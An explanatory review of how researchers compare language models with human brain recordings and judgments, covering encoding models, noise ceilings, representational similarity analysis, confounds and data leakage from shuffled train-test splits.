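# Neural and behavioural evidence for human-like representations in AI models

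## What it means to say a model represents something as people do

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. English readers easily tell them apart by using word order to work out who bit whom. A program that only counted the words would find no difference between the two sentences.

Neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists compare AI models, mostly language models, with human minds and brains. They run a model on the same sentences that people read or hear, take numbers from inside the model, and check whether those numbers predict something about the people, such as a brain scan or a rating of how alike two sentences are. A *match* is any measured correspondence of this kind. Matches are common, and some are presented in the news as findings about understanding. For instance, HealthDay's *Study Finds Human Language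 Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words* (2026) reported that the brain may understand spoken language in a way "surprisingly similar" to how AI processes words. The underlying finding was narrower, namely that later brain responses to a spoken story matched deeper layers of AI language models.

A real match between a model and brain activity can lead to a false conclusion about what the model represents. Suppose a researcher describes each word with two numbers, (3, 1) for "dog", (1, 5) for "man" and (2, 0) for "bit", and describes a sentence by averaging its words. Leaving out "the", "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" both average to (2, 2), which doesn't show who bit whom. The averages could still predict brain scans fairly well if the volunteers read about many topics, because both the averages and brain activity differ between a sentence about dogs and one about mortgages.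 But the researcher would be wrong to conclude from this match that the averages capture what the sentences mean. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in a review of the field in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, note that averaging may give similar vectors to sentences with the same vocabulary and opposite meanings.

### Vectors, layers and word embeddings

In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", a good model assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". To compute these probabilities, the model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The textbook prints a vector of 50 numbers that begins 0.2638, −0.3183, −1.095. Researchers mostly care about where a vector lies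 relative to others. The vector for "sweet" lies close to those for "honey" and "candy" and further from the one for "soup".

Text alone can produce such an arrangement. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) count how often words occur near each other in Wikipedia. "Cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, "strawberry" occurs near "pie" 60 times, and "digital" occurs near "pie" 5 times and near "computer" 1,670 times. Each word's counts form a vector, and the vectors for "cherry" and "strawberry" are similar even though the counting program has no information about fruit. Word2vec and GloVe, two programs from the 2010s, compress the same kind of information into shorter vectors. They produce *static word embeddings*, which give each word one vector that is the same in every sentence.

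A static embedding gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so it cannot represent a meaning that depends on the surrounding words. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired" or "because it was too wide". "It" means the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. The transformer, the standard design for large language models, starts with a fixed vector for each word and revises it through a series of *layers*. Each layer computes a new vector for each word by combining that word's vector from the previous layer with the vectors of other words in the context. Components called attention heads set how much each of those other words contributes. A model may have 12 to 96 layers, or more.

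A *model vector* is the list of numbers that a model computes for a word or sentence at a given layer. A word in a sentence therefore has dozens of vectors, one per layer, and a match at layer 9 need not hold at layer 30. Most current models process text from left to right, so in "the dog bit the man" the vector for "dog" depends only on "the dog" and cannot reflect whether the dog bites or gets bitten. Researchers who want one vector for a whole sentence often use the vector at the closing full stop, because by then the model has processed every word.

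### What brain recordings measure

Brain evidence comes from instruments that differ greatly in speed. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen. When neurons in a region become more active, fresh blood brings more oxygen than they use, which slightly changes the signal the scanner picks up. fMRI locates activity to within millimetres, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the signal doesn't peak until six to eight seconds after the neurons were active. A person reads "the dog bit the man" in under two seconds, so the scanner records something close to a single blurred response to the whole sentence. This makes it hard to recover the order in which the brain processed "dog", "bit" and "man".

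Electrodes record voltage directly and fast enough to follow language as it unfolds. Electrodes on the scalp (EEG) track activity millisecond by millisecond, but the skull blurs the signal so much that researchers can locate its source only to within centimetres. Electrodes on the surface of the brain (ECoG) are precise to less than a millisecond and to within millimetres. Only patients have them, mostly people awaiting surgery for epilepsy or a brain tumour, and the electrodes cover only the part of the brain where surgeons put them.

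Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors outside the head to record the magnetic fields produced by the brain's own currents. It has millisecond timing and localises activity better than scalp electrodes do, although it largely misses deep structures and the crowns of the brain's folds. In the MEG study *Language at a glance*, 36 native English speakers saw three-word stimuli for 300 milliseconds and had only to say whether a second stimulus was identical, a task that required no understanding. Even so, the temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, responded more strongly to simple sentences than to unstructured lists of words, starting at 125 milliseconds. An fMRI scanner could have detected a difference, but not that it began so early.

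Brain-recording devices measure blood oxygen, voltage or magnetic fields. To draw a conclusion about meaning from these measurements, a researcher has to choose how to compare them with a model, and the conclusion depends on that choice as much as on the recording.

### What people do, and what models answer

Human behaviour is a separate source of evidence. Researchers time how long people look at each word, or ask them to rate similarity or choose among items. In SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people scored for similarity from 0 to 10, "vanish" and "disappear" score 9.8, "muscle" and "bone" 3.65, and "hole" and "agreement" 0.3. In a triadic task, people instead judge similarity among three items at a time, and many such judgments together yield a map of which concepts people group. A rating results from whatever a person did with the words, including deliberate thought. A brain recording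 also picks up much that never reaches a judgment, such as the processing of letter shapes, so a model that is close to people on one measure may not be close on the other.

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested people and models on the dog-and-man problem. They wrote 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and compared each with two variants. One variant, "the author was saved by the lawyer", describes the same event in different grammar. The other, "the author saved the lawyer", keeps the grammar but reverses the event. Both reuse the original nouns and verb, so shared vocabulary cannot favour one over the other by much. People who rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 100 rated the sentence describing the same event as more similar to the original. In the models, the vector for the sentence describing the reversed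 event was closer to the original's.

This held in all four models that the team tested, BERT, GPT2-Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon, which range from 110 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). All four are small and old by the standards of late 2026, when the largest models have trillions of parameters, so the result doesn't show whether the same is true of current systems. Some attention heads in BERT did track who acted on whom, but this information had much less influence on the overall vector than it has on human judgment.

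A model's own answers to questions such as who bit whom are a third kind of evidence, and the easiest to collect. They are behavioural evidence about the model, and they can disagree with its vectors. Denning and colleagues deliberately avoided them. To answer, a model must also handle the question and words such as "agent", so a wrong answer may reflect trouble with the question. A right answer may come from a shallow rule or a template in the training text, and may change when the wording does. These are good reasons to examine the model's vectors, but a vector can contain information that plays no part in the model's output. If a model reliably gets role reversals right in new wordings but its vectors look insensitive to them, the researcher's method of comparing the vectors may well be at fault.

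### Four claims of rising strength

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), a "human-like" model should perform as people do and have internal representations and computations that mirror theirs. Most published matches between models and people fall well short of that standard. They support one of four claims of differing strength.

The weakest claim is that the model predicts human data. Suppose a researcher uses 200 sentences to fit a regression from model vectors to the activity of one brain area, and its predictions for 50 new sentences correlate at 0.3 with the recordings. This makes the claim true, but it does not show that the model arranges sentences as the brain does, because a regression gives weight to whichever numbers in the vector help and very little to the rest. If the brain area responds more to long sentences and a few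 of the numbers track length, those few can produce the whole correlation while thousands of others follow a pattern not found in people.

Saying that a model and people have the same similarity structure means that they treat the same pairs of things as alike, which researchers test with representational similarity analysis (RSA). For example, people might rate the similarity of all 190 pairs among 20 animals, and the distances between a model's vectors might put those pairs in nearly the same order, with wolf near dog, trout near salmon, and the two groups far apart. Such a match is less likely to happen by chance than one good score. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), which compared people and models on idioms, sarcasm and other non-literal language, found differences in the structure of responses that can't be seen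 in a single score. GPT-4, a model from 2023, came closest to people but was still less consistent with them than they were with one another.

Even if a model and people represented exactly the same similarities among animals, they might arrive at them differently. People may rely on size, movement and danger, while the model relies on which words occur near the animals' names. *Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues, 2024) draws on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the steps by which it computes it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. The paper argues that similar representations are mainly evidence about what a system computes. It points out that networks of quite different design, including GPT-style models, BERT and older recurrent networks that take in words one at a time, all produce vectors that correlate with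 brain activity, and that researchers do not agree on which does so best. These networks cannot all work as the brain does in the respects in which their designs differ.

A claim of shared mechanism therefore needs evidence about the steps each system goes through. Suppose experimenters switch off a few units in a model, and it begins to confuse "the dog bit the man" with "the man bit the dog" while still defining "dog" and "bite" correctly. They then briefly disrupt a patch of cortex in volunteers, who make the same confusion on the same sentences and no other errors. Tosato and colleagues hold that such comparable effects would suggest that the model and the brain run equivalent algorithms. The effects would not prove it, because different mechanisms can fail in similar ways. Shared steps would also not amount to shared meaning, since two identical calculators go through the same operations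 when a shepherd adds up sheep and a shopkeeper adds up coins.

The strongest claim is that the model represents the same meaning as people do. For example, a model's state for "bite" would concern the same events in the world as a person's idea of a bite. It would apply to a crocodile on film as readily as to a dog in a story, and it would lead to predictions of pain and a wound. This claim raises what philosophers call the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a system come to be about anything outside it. Some critics deny that a model trained only on text can represent meaning in this way. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a model's words do have meaning, because the patterns in which words occur together are related to the patterns in which objects, properties and relations occur together in the world. If that is right, similarity structure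 contributes much more to meaning than the example of the calculators suggests. However, the same similarity structure can fit more than one set of things, so something else has to determine which set the words are about.

The four claims are ordered by how much evidence they require, but a claim that requires more evidence does not always imply those that require less. For example, two people can mean the same thing by "seven times eight" even if one recalls the answer and the other adds up eights.

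These distinctions matter in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a model works from its internal structure and computation. Researchers find patterns of activity inside models and label them "emotion" or "reasoning", words whose usual meanings come from people. Someone who hears that a model contains a "fear" pattern will expect what goes with fear in a person, such as caution and narrowed attention. The evidence may be only that the pattern becomes active on texts that people would call fearful, which supports a claim about prediction. An engineer who monitors the pattern to forecast what the model will do next needs a claim about mechanism. The term "neural network" also comes from another field. Jurafsky and Martin say it survives for historical reasons, because the idea began in the 1940s with a simplified model of the neuron, though modern language networks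 no longer draw on it. Ratings of emotion words illustrate the difference between prediction and mechanism. In ratings that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, "heartbreak" scores 2.5 for pleasantness, 5.7 for intensity and 3.6 for control. A model that output all three numbers exactly would predict how people rate the word, but this would not show whether anything in the model works as sadness does in a person.

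## How a match with brain activity is scored

Researchers usually score the match between a language model and brain activity in one of two ways. They fit an *encoding model*, a regression that predicts brain activity from the model's vectors, or they use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures whether sentences with similar vectors in the model also produce similar brain activity. Both methods reduce thousands of measurements to one score, which can be high for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

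### Building an encoding model

In a dataset known as Pereira2018, volunteers read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. The larger of its two experiments has nine volunteers and 384 sentences. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the dataset gives one number for each voxel's response to each sentence. To build an encoding model, a researcher runs the same sentences through a language model such as GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Any one layer of GPT2-XL yields a vector of 1,600 numbers for a sentence. The encoding model predicts a voxel's response as a weighted sum of those numbers:

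predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆₀₀x₁₆₀₀

The x's come from the language model and stay fixed. The researcher fits the weights, w₁ to w₁₆₀₀, separately for each voxel. Ordinary linear regression chooses the weights that make the sum of squared errors smallest. But with 1,600 weights and only about 300 sentences to learn from, it can reproduce every response exactly, including the noise. Weights fitted to noise predict the responses to new sentences badly.

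Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights. It is the standard choice in the field, according to Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. It finds the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·w)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the voxel's response to sentence i, xᵢ is the model vector for that sentence, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. If X is the table of training vectors and I is the identity matrix, the solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. When each vector has only one number, this becomes w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ), so a λ of zero gives ordinary regression and a λ equal to Σx² halves the weight. The researcher tries several values of λ on some of the training sentences and keeps the one that predicts best.

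Researchers compute the score on sentences they did not use to fit the weights. They commonly fit the weights on 80% of the sentences, predict the brain's responses to the other 20%, and do this five times, leaving out a different fifth each time. For continuous speech, they also have to allow for the slow blood-oxygen signal. In one dataset of spoken stories, researchers usually pair each scan with the word the volunteer heard about four seconds earlier.

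### From predictions to a score

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, define the brain score as

R² = 1 − MSE(model) / MSE(mean only)

R² is 1 − MSE(encoding model)/MSE(mean only), where MSE is the mean squared error on the held-out sentences and "mean only" is a baseline that always predicts the voxel's average response in the training data. Suppose a voxel's responses to four held-out sentences are 2, 4, 6 and 4, and its training average is 4. The baseline's squared errors are 4, 0, 4 and 0, so its MSE is 2. An encoding model that predicts 3, 4, 5 and 4 has an MSE of 0.5, so its R² is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. R² is negative when the encoding model's error is larger than the baseline's.

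Many studies instead report Pearson's correlation r between predicted and actual responses, and the two measures can disagree. If the encoding model had predicted 0, 4, 8 and 4, r would be 1, because the predictions rise and fall when the responses do. R² would be 0, because the predictions swing twice as far as the responses and are no closer to them on average than a constant guess of 4. Readers comparing scores from two papers therefore need to check which measure each one used.

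The choice of layer also affects the score. GPT2-XL has 48 layers, so researchers can build 48 encoding models from it, and they usually report the best one. The highest of 48 noisy scores will tend to be too high even if all the layers are equally good. GloVe, a static word embedding, has only one set of vectors and so produces only one score. Researchers can remove this advantage by choosing the layer on separate data. Hadidi and colleagues tried 48 settings for very simple rival models, to match GPT2-XL's 48 layers, and got nearly the same results when they made the choice on separate data.

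The last step is to allow for noise. Suppose only 10% of the variation in a voxel's responses depends on the sentences, and the other 90% comes from head movements, the scanner, and the volunteer's unrelated thoughts. Even a perfect theory of the brain's response to sentences would then have an R² of 0.10, which corresponds to a correlation of √0.10, or about 0.32. This best attainable score is the *noise ceiling*. Researchers often divide a model's score by the ceiling, so that the model isn't penalised for failing to predict noise. The perfect theory would then score 0.32/0.32, or 100%.

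### The founding claim

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) produced the best-known result in this field by dividing by the ceiling. It tested 43 language models, including static word embeddings such as GloVe, older recurrent networks, and transformers such as BERT and GPT-2, on three sets of brain recordings. The first set was Pereira2018, with ten volunteers. The second came from electrodes on the brains of five patients who read 52 eight-word sentences one word at a time. The third came from five people who listened to stories of about five minutes each in an fMRI scanner. The team used only recordings from the language network, which they located in each person by finding where the brain responded more to sentences than to strings of invented words.

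GPT2-XL did best overall, scoring close to 100% of the noise ceiling on Pereira2018 and the electrode recordings, and 32% on the stories. The paper describes the first two scores as nearly 100% of the "explainable variance", which many readers may take to mean the model accounts for nearly everything the language network does.

The ceilings were low, however, at 0.32 for Pereira2018, 0.17 for the electrodes and 0.20 for the stories. Schrimpf and colleagues divided correlations by these ceilings, so a score near 100% on Pereira2018 means a correlation of about 0.32 between predicted and recorded responses. Predictions with that score could account for about 10% of the total variation in the responses (the square of the correlation), compared with about 3% for the electrodes. For comparison, the paper cites a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys.

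A reader who takes a ratio of correlations as a share of variance will also overestimate how much the model explains, for any score between 0 and 100%. The share of explainable variance is the square of the ratio, so a model with half the ceiling correlation accounts for only a quarter of that variance. GPT2-XL's 32% on the stories corresponds to about 10% of the explainable variance.

Schrimpf and colleagues estimated the ceiling by predicting each person's recordings from those of the other people and extrapolating to an infinitely large group. With only five to ten people per dataset, the estimate could be far too high or too low, and the score depends heavily on it. A raw correlation of 0.16 is 94% of a ceiling of 0.17 but 64% of a ceiling of 0.25. The method also treats any response shared across people as explainable, whatever feature of the sentences causes it. If everyone's language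 network responds more to long sentences, a model can score higher by predicting that effect.

Schrimpf and colleagues inferred from the differences among the 43 models that the brain's language system, like the best models, is "optimized for predictive processing in the service of meaning extraction". Models that were better at predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, showed no such relation. Models with higher brain scores also tended to be better at predicting how long 179 people took to read each word of a set of stories (a correlation of 0.65), so the neural and behavioural evidence agreed in this study.

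The correlation alone is not enough to support this inference. The 43 models differed in size, design and training text as well as in how well they predicted words, and a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in their brain scores. To isolate the effect of next-word prediction, researchers would have to train one design from scratch on many different tasks, which Schrimpf and colleagues said was too expensive. One of their own results also fits poorly with the idea that training to predict words makes a model brain-like. An untrained GPT2-XL, with random weights, averaged about 51% of the ceiling across the three datasets, whereas random vectors of the same size, used without a transformer, stayed below 15%. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as a sign that the transformer design itself contributes to the match. Hadidi and colleagues have since reanalysed the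 same recordings and challenged both that interpretation and the link with next-word prediction.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the brain, like the model, has the goal of predicting words. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, suggest that learning to predict words may lead a model to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, and that the brain could use the same features without having prediction as its goal. For example, both might track whether a noun is singular or plural, the model because this helps it predict "is" or "are" and the brain because a listener needs to know whether the speaker means one dog or several. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* makes the related point that a model that closely resembles the brain should predict brain activity, so failure to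 predict it counts against a resemblance, but success doesn't prove one.

### How much of the vector the score depends on

A high brain score does not show how much of the model vector contributed to it. Paris and Finn measured this in October 2026 in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*. They used recordings from patients with electrodes in or on the brain, nine of whom listened to a 30-minute podcast and three of whom watched the film *Cars 2*, and from eight people who heard stories in an fMRI scanner. The models were GPT-2, GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and RoBERTa Large, along with an untrained GPT-2. The largest and newest of these, Llama 3 8B, has 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024.

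Their method, reduced-rank regression, starts by fitting one encoding model to all the recording sites together. Its predictions are Ŷ = XW, where X holds the model vectors and W the weights. Activity at many sites rises and falls together, so a few shared patterns account for most of Ŷ. Paris and Finn take the k strongest patterns, V_k, and compute WV_k, the k directions in the model's vector space that produce them. They then keep only each vector's position along those k directions, fit a new encoding model, and test it on held-out data. They repeat this with larger values of k, starting from 1 and roughly doubling each time, to see how many directions are enough.

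Just 1–3% of the vector's dimensions were enough to recover the full score. For GPT2-XL's 1,600-number vectors, that is 16 to 48 dimensions, and the average on the podcast recordings was 20. A reduced model often predicted better than the full one, presumably because it had fewer irrelevant inputs from which to learn noise. Each of these dimensions is a weighted mixture of all 1,600 numbers, so the result doesn't mean that 20 of the numbers would be enough on their own. The remaining dimensions may still contain information that the brain represents, since they may duplicate information in the first 20 or relate to activity that the instruments couldn't pick up.

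Paris and Finn leave open why so few directions suffice. Brain recordings may be so coarse that they contain only a few dozen dimensions of usable signal, or the model vectors may lack much of what the brain represents. In either case, the full score of a model's best layer is evidence of a match in perhaps 2% of that layer's dimensions. The directions aren't specific to one person, because those the team learned from some participants worked almost as well for participants whose recordings they had left out. They carried over less well between datasets.

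It is harder to establish what information the directions contain. The loudness of the speaker's voice was easier to decode from the brain-predictive directions than from an equal number of directions along which the vectors varied most, even though the models had received only a written transcript. Paris and Finn suggest that some features of the text correlate with how loudly people speak, and that these features help predict the brain's response to speech. The features that stood out also depended on the recording method. They were similar across the two electrode datasets (a correlation of 0.70), but those in fMRI were not similar to either (−0.11 and −0.12). For instance, the concreteness of a word's meaning stood out in fMRI but not in the electrode recordings. A researcher with only the fMRI data might therefore conclude that models and brains match because both represent concreteness,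 which the electrode data would not support.

Some evidence suggests that such matches aren't merely a by-product of large vectors. A regression that uses thousands of numbers might predict brain activity by chance. But in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) still found correlations between language models and fMRI responses after reducing the number of dimensions, and with new measures of similarity. Even when a match is real, though, an encoding model doesn't identify the feature behind it.

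A good score can be misleading when nobody has checked which feature produced it. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) used recordings from macaques that had seen objects pasted onto random backgrounds. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects, and researchers use them to rank image-recognition networks by how well they model object recognition. Malhotra and Bowers fitted encoding models in the standard way and then tested them on 168 pairs of images. In one condition, the network and the monkey received the same image. In the other, they received the same object from the same viewpoint but on different backgrounds. If the scores had reflected object recognition, changing the background should have made little difference, but the scores fell by more than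 half in all four networks tested.

Scores that depend on the wrong features may also fail to separate good models from bad ones. *Only Brains Align with Brains*, a 2026 paper on vision, notes that networks that differ in many ways get similar brain scores, which raises the question of whether the usual measures can identify the more brain-like network.

### Comparing similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a model with the brain without fitting any weights. The researcher presents the same sentences to the model and to people, then computes how similar the model's vectors are for every pair of sentences, and how similar the patterns of brain activity are for the same pairs. The score is the correlation between these two lists of similarities. Because only the similarities are compared, the model can have 1,600 numbers per sentence and the brain recording 12,000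 voxels.

The following example uses four sentences and invented similarities:

- A: the dog bit the man
- B: the man bit the dog
- C: the hound bit the man
- D: the nurse called the doctor

| Pair | Model similarity | Brain similarity | Model rank | Brain rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1 | 3 |
| A and C | 0.86 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.84 | 0.45 | 3 | 2 |
| A and D | 0.12 | 0.12 | 4 | 4 |
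| B and D | 0.11 | 0.11 | 5 | 5 |
| C and D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 6 | 6 |

In this example, the brain's responses to A and C are the most similar, because a dog bites a man in both. The model's representations of A and B are the most similar, because A and B contain the same words, even though they describe opposite events. A researcher would have to conclude that the model does not represent who did what to whom as the brain does.

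This isn't visible in the overall score. Spearman's correlation, a common choice for RSA, compares ranks. When no ranks are tied, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. The differences in the table are 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so Σd² is 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. That would be a very strong match by the standards of published studies. For the three pairs that share vocabulary (A, B and C with one another), Σd² is still 6 but n is 3, so the correlation is 1 − 36/24, or −0.50.

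Sentence D produces the high score. In both systems, this sentence about a nurse and a doctor is unlike the three about dogs and bites, so its three pairs fall at the bottom of both lists. Adding more unrelated sentences would raise the score further. Suppose a fifth sentence concerned mortgages, and both systems ranked its four pairs identically and below the top three. The correlation across all ten pairs would rise to 0.96, with no change in how the model handles the biting sentences. A study with 200 sentences on varied topics has 19,900 pairs, and nearly all of them are as easy to tell apart as the nurse and dog sentences. Researchers who want to test for sentence meaning can construct pairs such as A and B and score those pairs separately.

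RSA can also miss a match that an encoding model would find. Suppose a model's vectors have one number that ranges from 0 to 100 and tracks the topic, and another that ranges from 0 to 1 and tracks which participant acted. The distances between vectors will depend almost entirely on the topic, so the second number will barely affect the RSA score. Ridge regression could still use the second number if it helped to predict a voxel, once the researcher had put both numbers on the same scale. The findings of Paris and Finn suggest that this difference matters in practice. They generally needed hundreds of directions when they kept those along which model vectors vary most, but only tens to reach the same score when they kept those that best predict the brain. RSA gives most weight to the directions that vary most, which were inefficient at predicting brain activity in their data.

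### High RSA scores from unlike systems

Two systems can get a high RSA score while responding to entirely different features. Suppose one system represents how shiny objects are and another represents their shape. Balloons and light bulbs are both shiny and have similar shapes, while dogs are neither shiny nor shaped like light bulbs. The two systems will produce nearly the same similarities for these objects, though neither has any information about what the other represents. Researchers call this a *second-order confound*. An ordinary confound is a property that varies with the property of interest, whereas in a second-order confound the similarities between items on one property vary with their similarities on the other.

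Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argued in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, that such confounds probably exist in the image sets that researchers use. The team had described its simulations at length in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). In one simulation, they trained an image-recognition network normally on photographs from ten categories, such as dogs, cats, ships and airplanes. They then trained a second network on copies in which they had changed a single pixel, whose position indicated the category. The second network learned to rely entirely on that pixel, classifying images perfectly when it was present and no better than chance when it was missing. The first network did not use the pixel.

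The researchers had placed the pixels so that categories that were similar in the first network had pixels close together. On images with these pixels, the two networks had an RSA score about as high as that between two normally trained networks. When the researchers moved the pixels to positions unrelated to these similarities, the score dropped sharply, although the second network relied on a pixel just as before, so the score depended on where the researchers put the pixels. Similarly, with small patches in suitable positions, a network that relied only on the patches matched recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

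Real photographs aren't arranged to copy the similarities in a monkey's brain, so in a further simulation the researchers placed the pixels using only the way categories naturally group together, rather than brain recordings. Pixels for animate things were close to each other and far from those for inanimate things, and within the animate group, pixels for faces were close together. The resulting network matched human visual cortex as well as a normally trained one did. Many real properties, such as colour and texture, may follow the same grouping, because a dog resembles a cat in most respects more than it resembles a ship. In language, topic can group sentences in the same way. Sentences about dogs resemble one another in vocabulary, concreteness and the events they describe, so a system that represents only one of these may appear to match a system that represents another.

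The simulations do not show that any published match is false. That would require finding the confound in a given study, which Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge they haven't done. Some philosophers would also dispute that the pixel network is a counterexample. In their view, representing something just means placing it in the right pattern of similarities with other things, so two systems with the same pattern represent the same thing, however they arrived at it. But the pixel network had this pattern only while the pixels were present, so these philosophers would have to accept that it represents dogs as a brain does when a photograph contains a single dot, but not when that dot is removed.

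Researchers can partly correct for known confounds by calculation. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) proposes regressing out the similarity of the inputs from both lists of similarities before comparing them. For sentences, a researcher could count the words each pair shares and remove whatever that count predicts. In the example of the dog, the man and the nurse, this would remove much of the agreement that produced the score of 0.83. But the calculation works only for confounds that the researcher has thought of and can measure, and natural photographs or stories may contain many others. Dujmović and colleagues therefore recommend changing the stimuli. If an experimenter showed people and networks matt balloons and polished porcelain dogs, a system that tracked shininess would no longer produce the same similarities as one that tracked shape.

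## Timing, sentence position and model size as sources of a false match

A brain score is good evidence only if the test data are new to the encoding model. Several influential studies, including the one by Schrimpf and colleagues, split scans from the same half-minute between the training and test sets, so much of the brain activity in the test set was not new, even though the sentences were. A sentence's position, its number of words and the length of a model's vectors can also raise a score, even if the model processes language quite differently from the brain.

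### How shuffled splits leak

Brain scans taken close together resemble each other regardless of what the volunteer is reading. The blood-oxygen signal rises and falls over several seconds, so a scan often contains part of the response to earlier words. Alertness and head position also change slowly. Statisticians call this resemblance between neighbouring measurements *autocorrelation*.

In Pereira2018, each sentence appeared for four seconds, with a four-second gap before the next, so a passage of four sentences took 32 seconds. If a volunteer's mind wandered for half a minute, a voxel's response might drop for all four sentences. Preprocessing removed drifts with periods longer than about 200 seconds, but this would not remove the effect of a half-minute lapse.

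Schrimpf and colleagues used *shuffled splits*, which assign sentences to the training and test sets at random, regardless of passage. If a fifth of the 384 sentences go into the test set, about 99% of those will have at least one other sentence from the same passage in the training set. The encoding model can then do well on a test sentence without any information about what it means. If the sentence's vector resembles those of the other sentences in its passage, the encoding model will predict a response close to theirs, including any effect of mind-wandering. Language models give sentences in a passage similar vectors because the sentences share a topic and researchers usually give the model the earlier sentences as context. *Contiguous splits* prevent most of this leak by keeping each passage or story entirely in either the training set or the test set.

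### A control without any language

To find out how much the leak matters, Feghhi and colleagues built vectors that contain no information about language and scored them as if they came from a language model. They called this control the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM).

For the 384 sentences of the larger Pereira2018 experiment, the control starts as a 384-by-384 identity matrix. Each row is the vector for one sentence, with a 1 in that sentence's own column and zeros elsewhere. These vectors can't predict anything about a test sentence, because its column contains only zeros in the training data and the regression can't learn a weight for it.

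The next step uses a bell curve to spread the 1 in each vector across neighbouring sentences in the same passage. The team tried 50 widths and kept the one that scored best, a standard deviation of 2.2 sentences. A curve of that width falls to about 0.90 of its peak one sentence away, 0.66 at two and 0.39 at three. Ignoring how the filter treats the ends of a passage, the first sentence's vector in a four-sentence passage becomes (1, 0.90, 0.66, 0.39, 0, 0, …) and the second's becomes (0.90, 1, 0.90, 0.66, 0, 0, …). The second sentence's vector overlaps heavily with those of its neighbours, so if that sentence is in the test set and its neighbours are in the training set, the regression predicts a response similar to theirs. Sentences from different passages don't overlap, so when researchers hold out a whole passage, the control can do no better than predict the average response.

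With shuffled splits, OASM predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did in both experiments of Pereira2018. Feghhi and colleagues then asked how much of the variance that GPT2-XL explained was also explained by OASM. They fitted a regression to both sets of vectors together and computed

share covered = 1 − [R²(both) − R²(OASM)] / R²(GPT2-XL)

For example, if GPT2-XL had an R² of 0.10 on its own, OASM had 0.15, and the two together had 0.17, GPT2-XL would add 0.02 to the control's R². That is a fifth of what GPT2-XL explains alone, so the control would account for the other 80%. The actual figures were 81.5% in the 384-sentence experiment and 62.7% in the 243-sentence one.

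Sentences in the same passage are also related in meaning, and some of the brain activity they share is a response to that meaning, so these percentages don't mean that four-fifths of GPT2-XL's score was noise. OASM captures this activity along with activity from mind-wandering, and shuffled splits can't separate the two. But the control shows that a model can score high on such a split without any knowledge of language.

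The leak raised some scores more than others, so researchers cannot rely on them to compare models or layers. With shuffled splits, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored best and the middle layers worst, whereas the middle layers scored best with contiguous splits. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. A researcher looking for the most brain-like stage of the model would therefore reach nearly opposite conclusions depending on the split.

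The size of the problem depends on the recording. In the electrode data, which are less autocorrelated than fMRI, the two splits ranked layers in broadly similar ways (correlation 0.62), although OASM still accounted for 57% of the variance GPT2-XL explained. In the fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, scans are only two seconds apart, and OASM's R² with shuffled splits was about 100 times that of GPT2-XL.

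### Which earlier findings change

Hadidi and colleagues, largely the same team, extended the analysis to 45 models, including newer ones from the Llama 3.2 family. GPT2-XL's scores fell under contiguous splits but stayed above zero. Schrimpf and colleagues had found that GPT-style models, which process text from left to right, predicted brain activity better than BERT-style models, which use the words on both sides. That advantage disappeared with contiguous splits and the best way of extracting vectors for each model.

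Part of the advantage of GPT-style models on Pereira2018 came from using the vector of each sentence's last token, which is always a full stop in that dataset. Even with contiguous splits, this choice made GPT-style models significantly better in 51% of the pairwise comparisons. Averaging or summing over all the tokens in the sentence reduced that share to below 10%.

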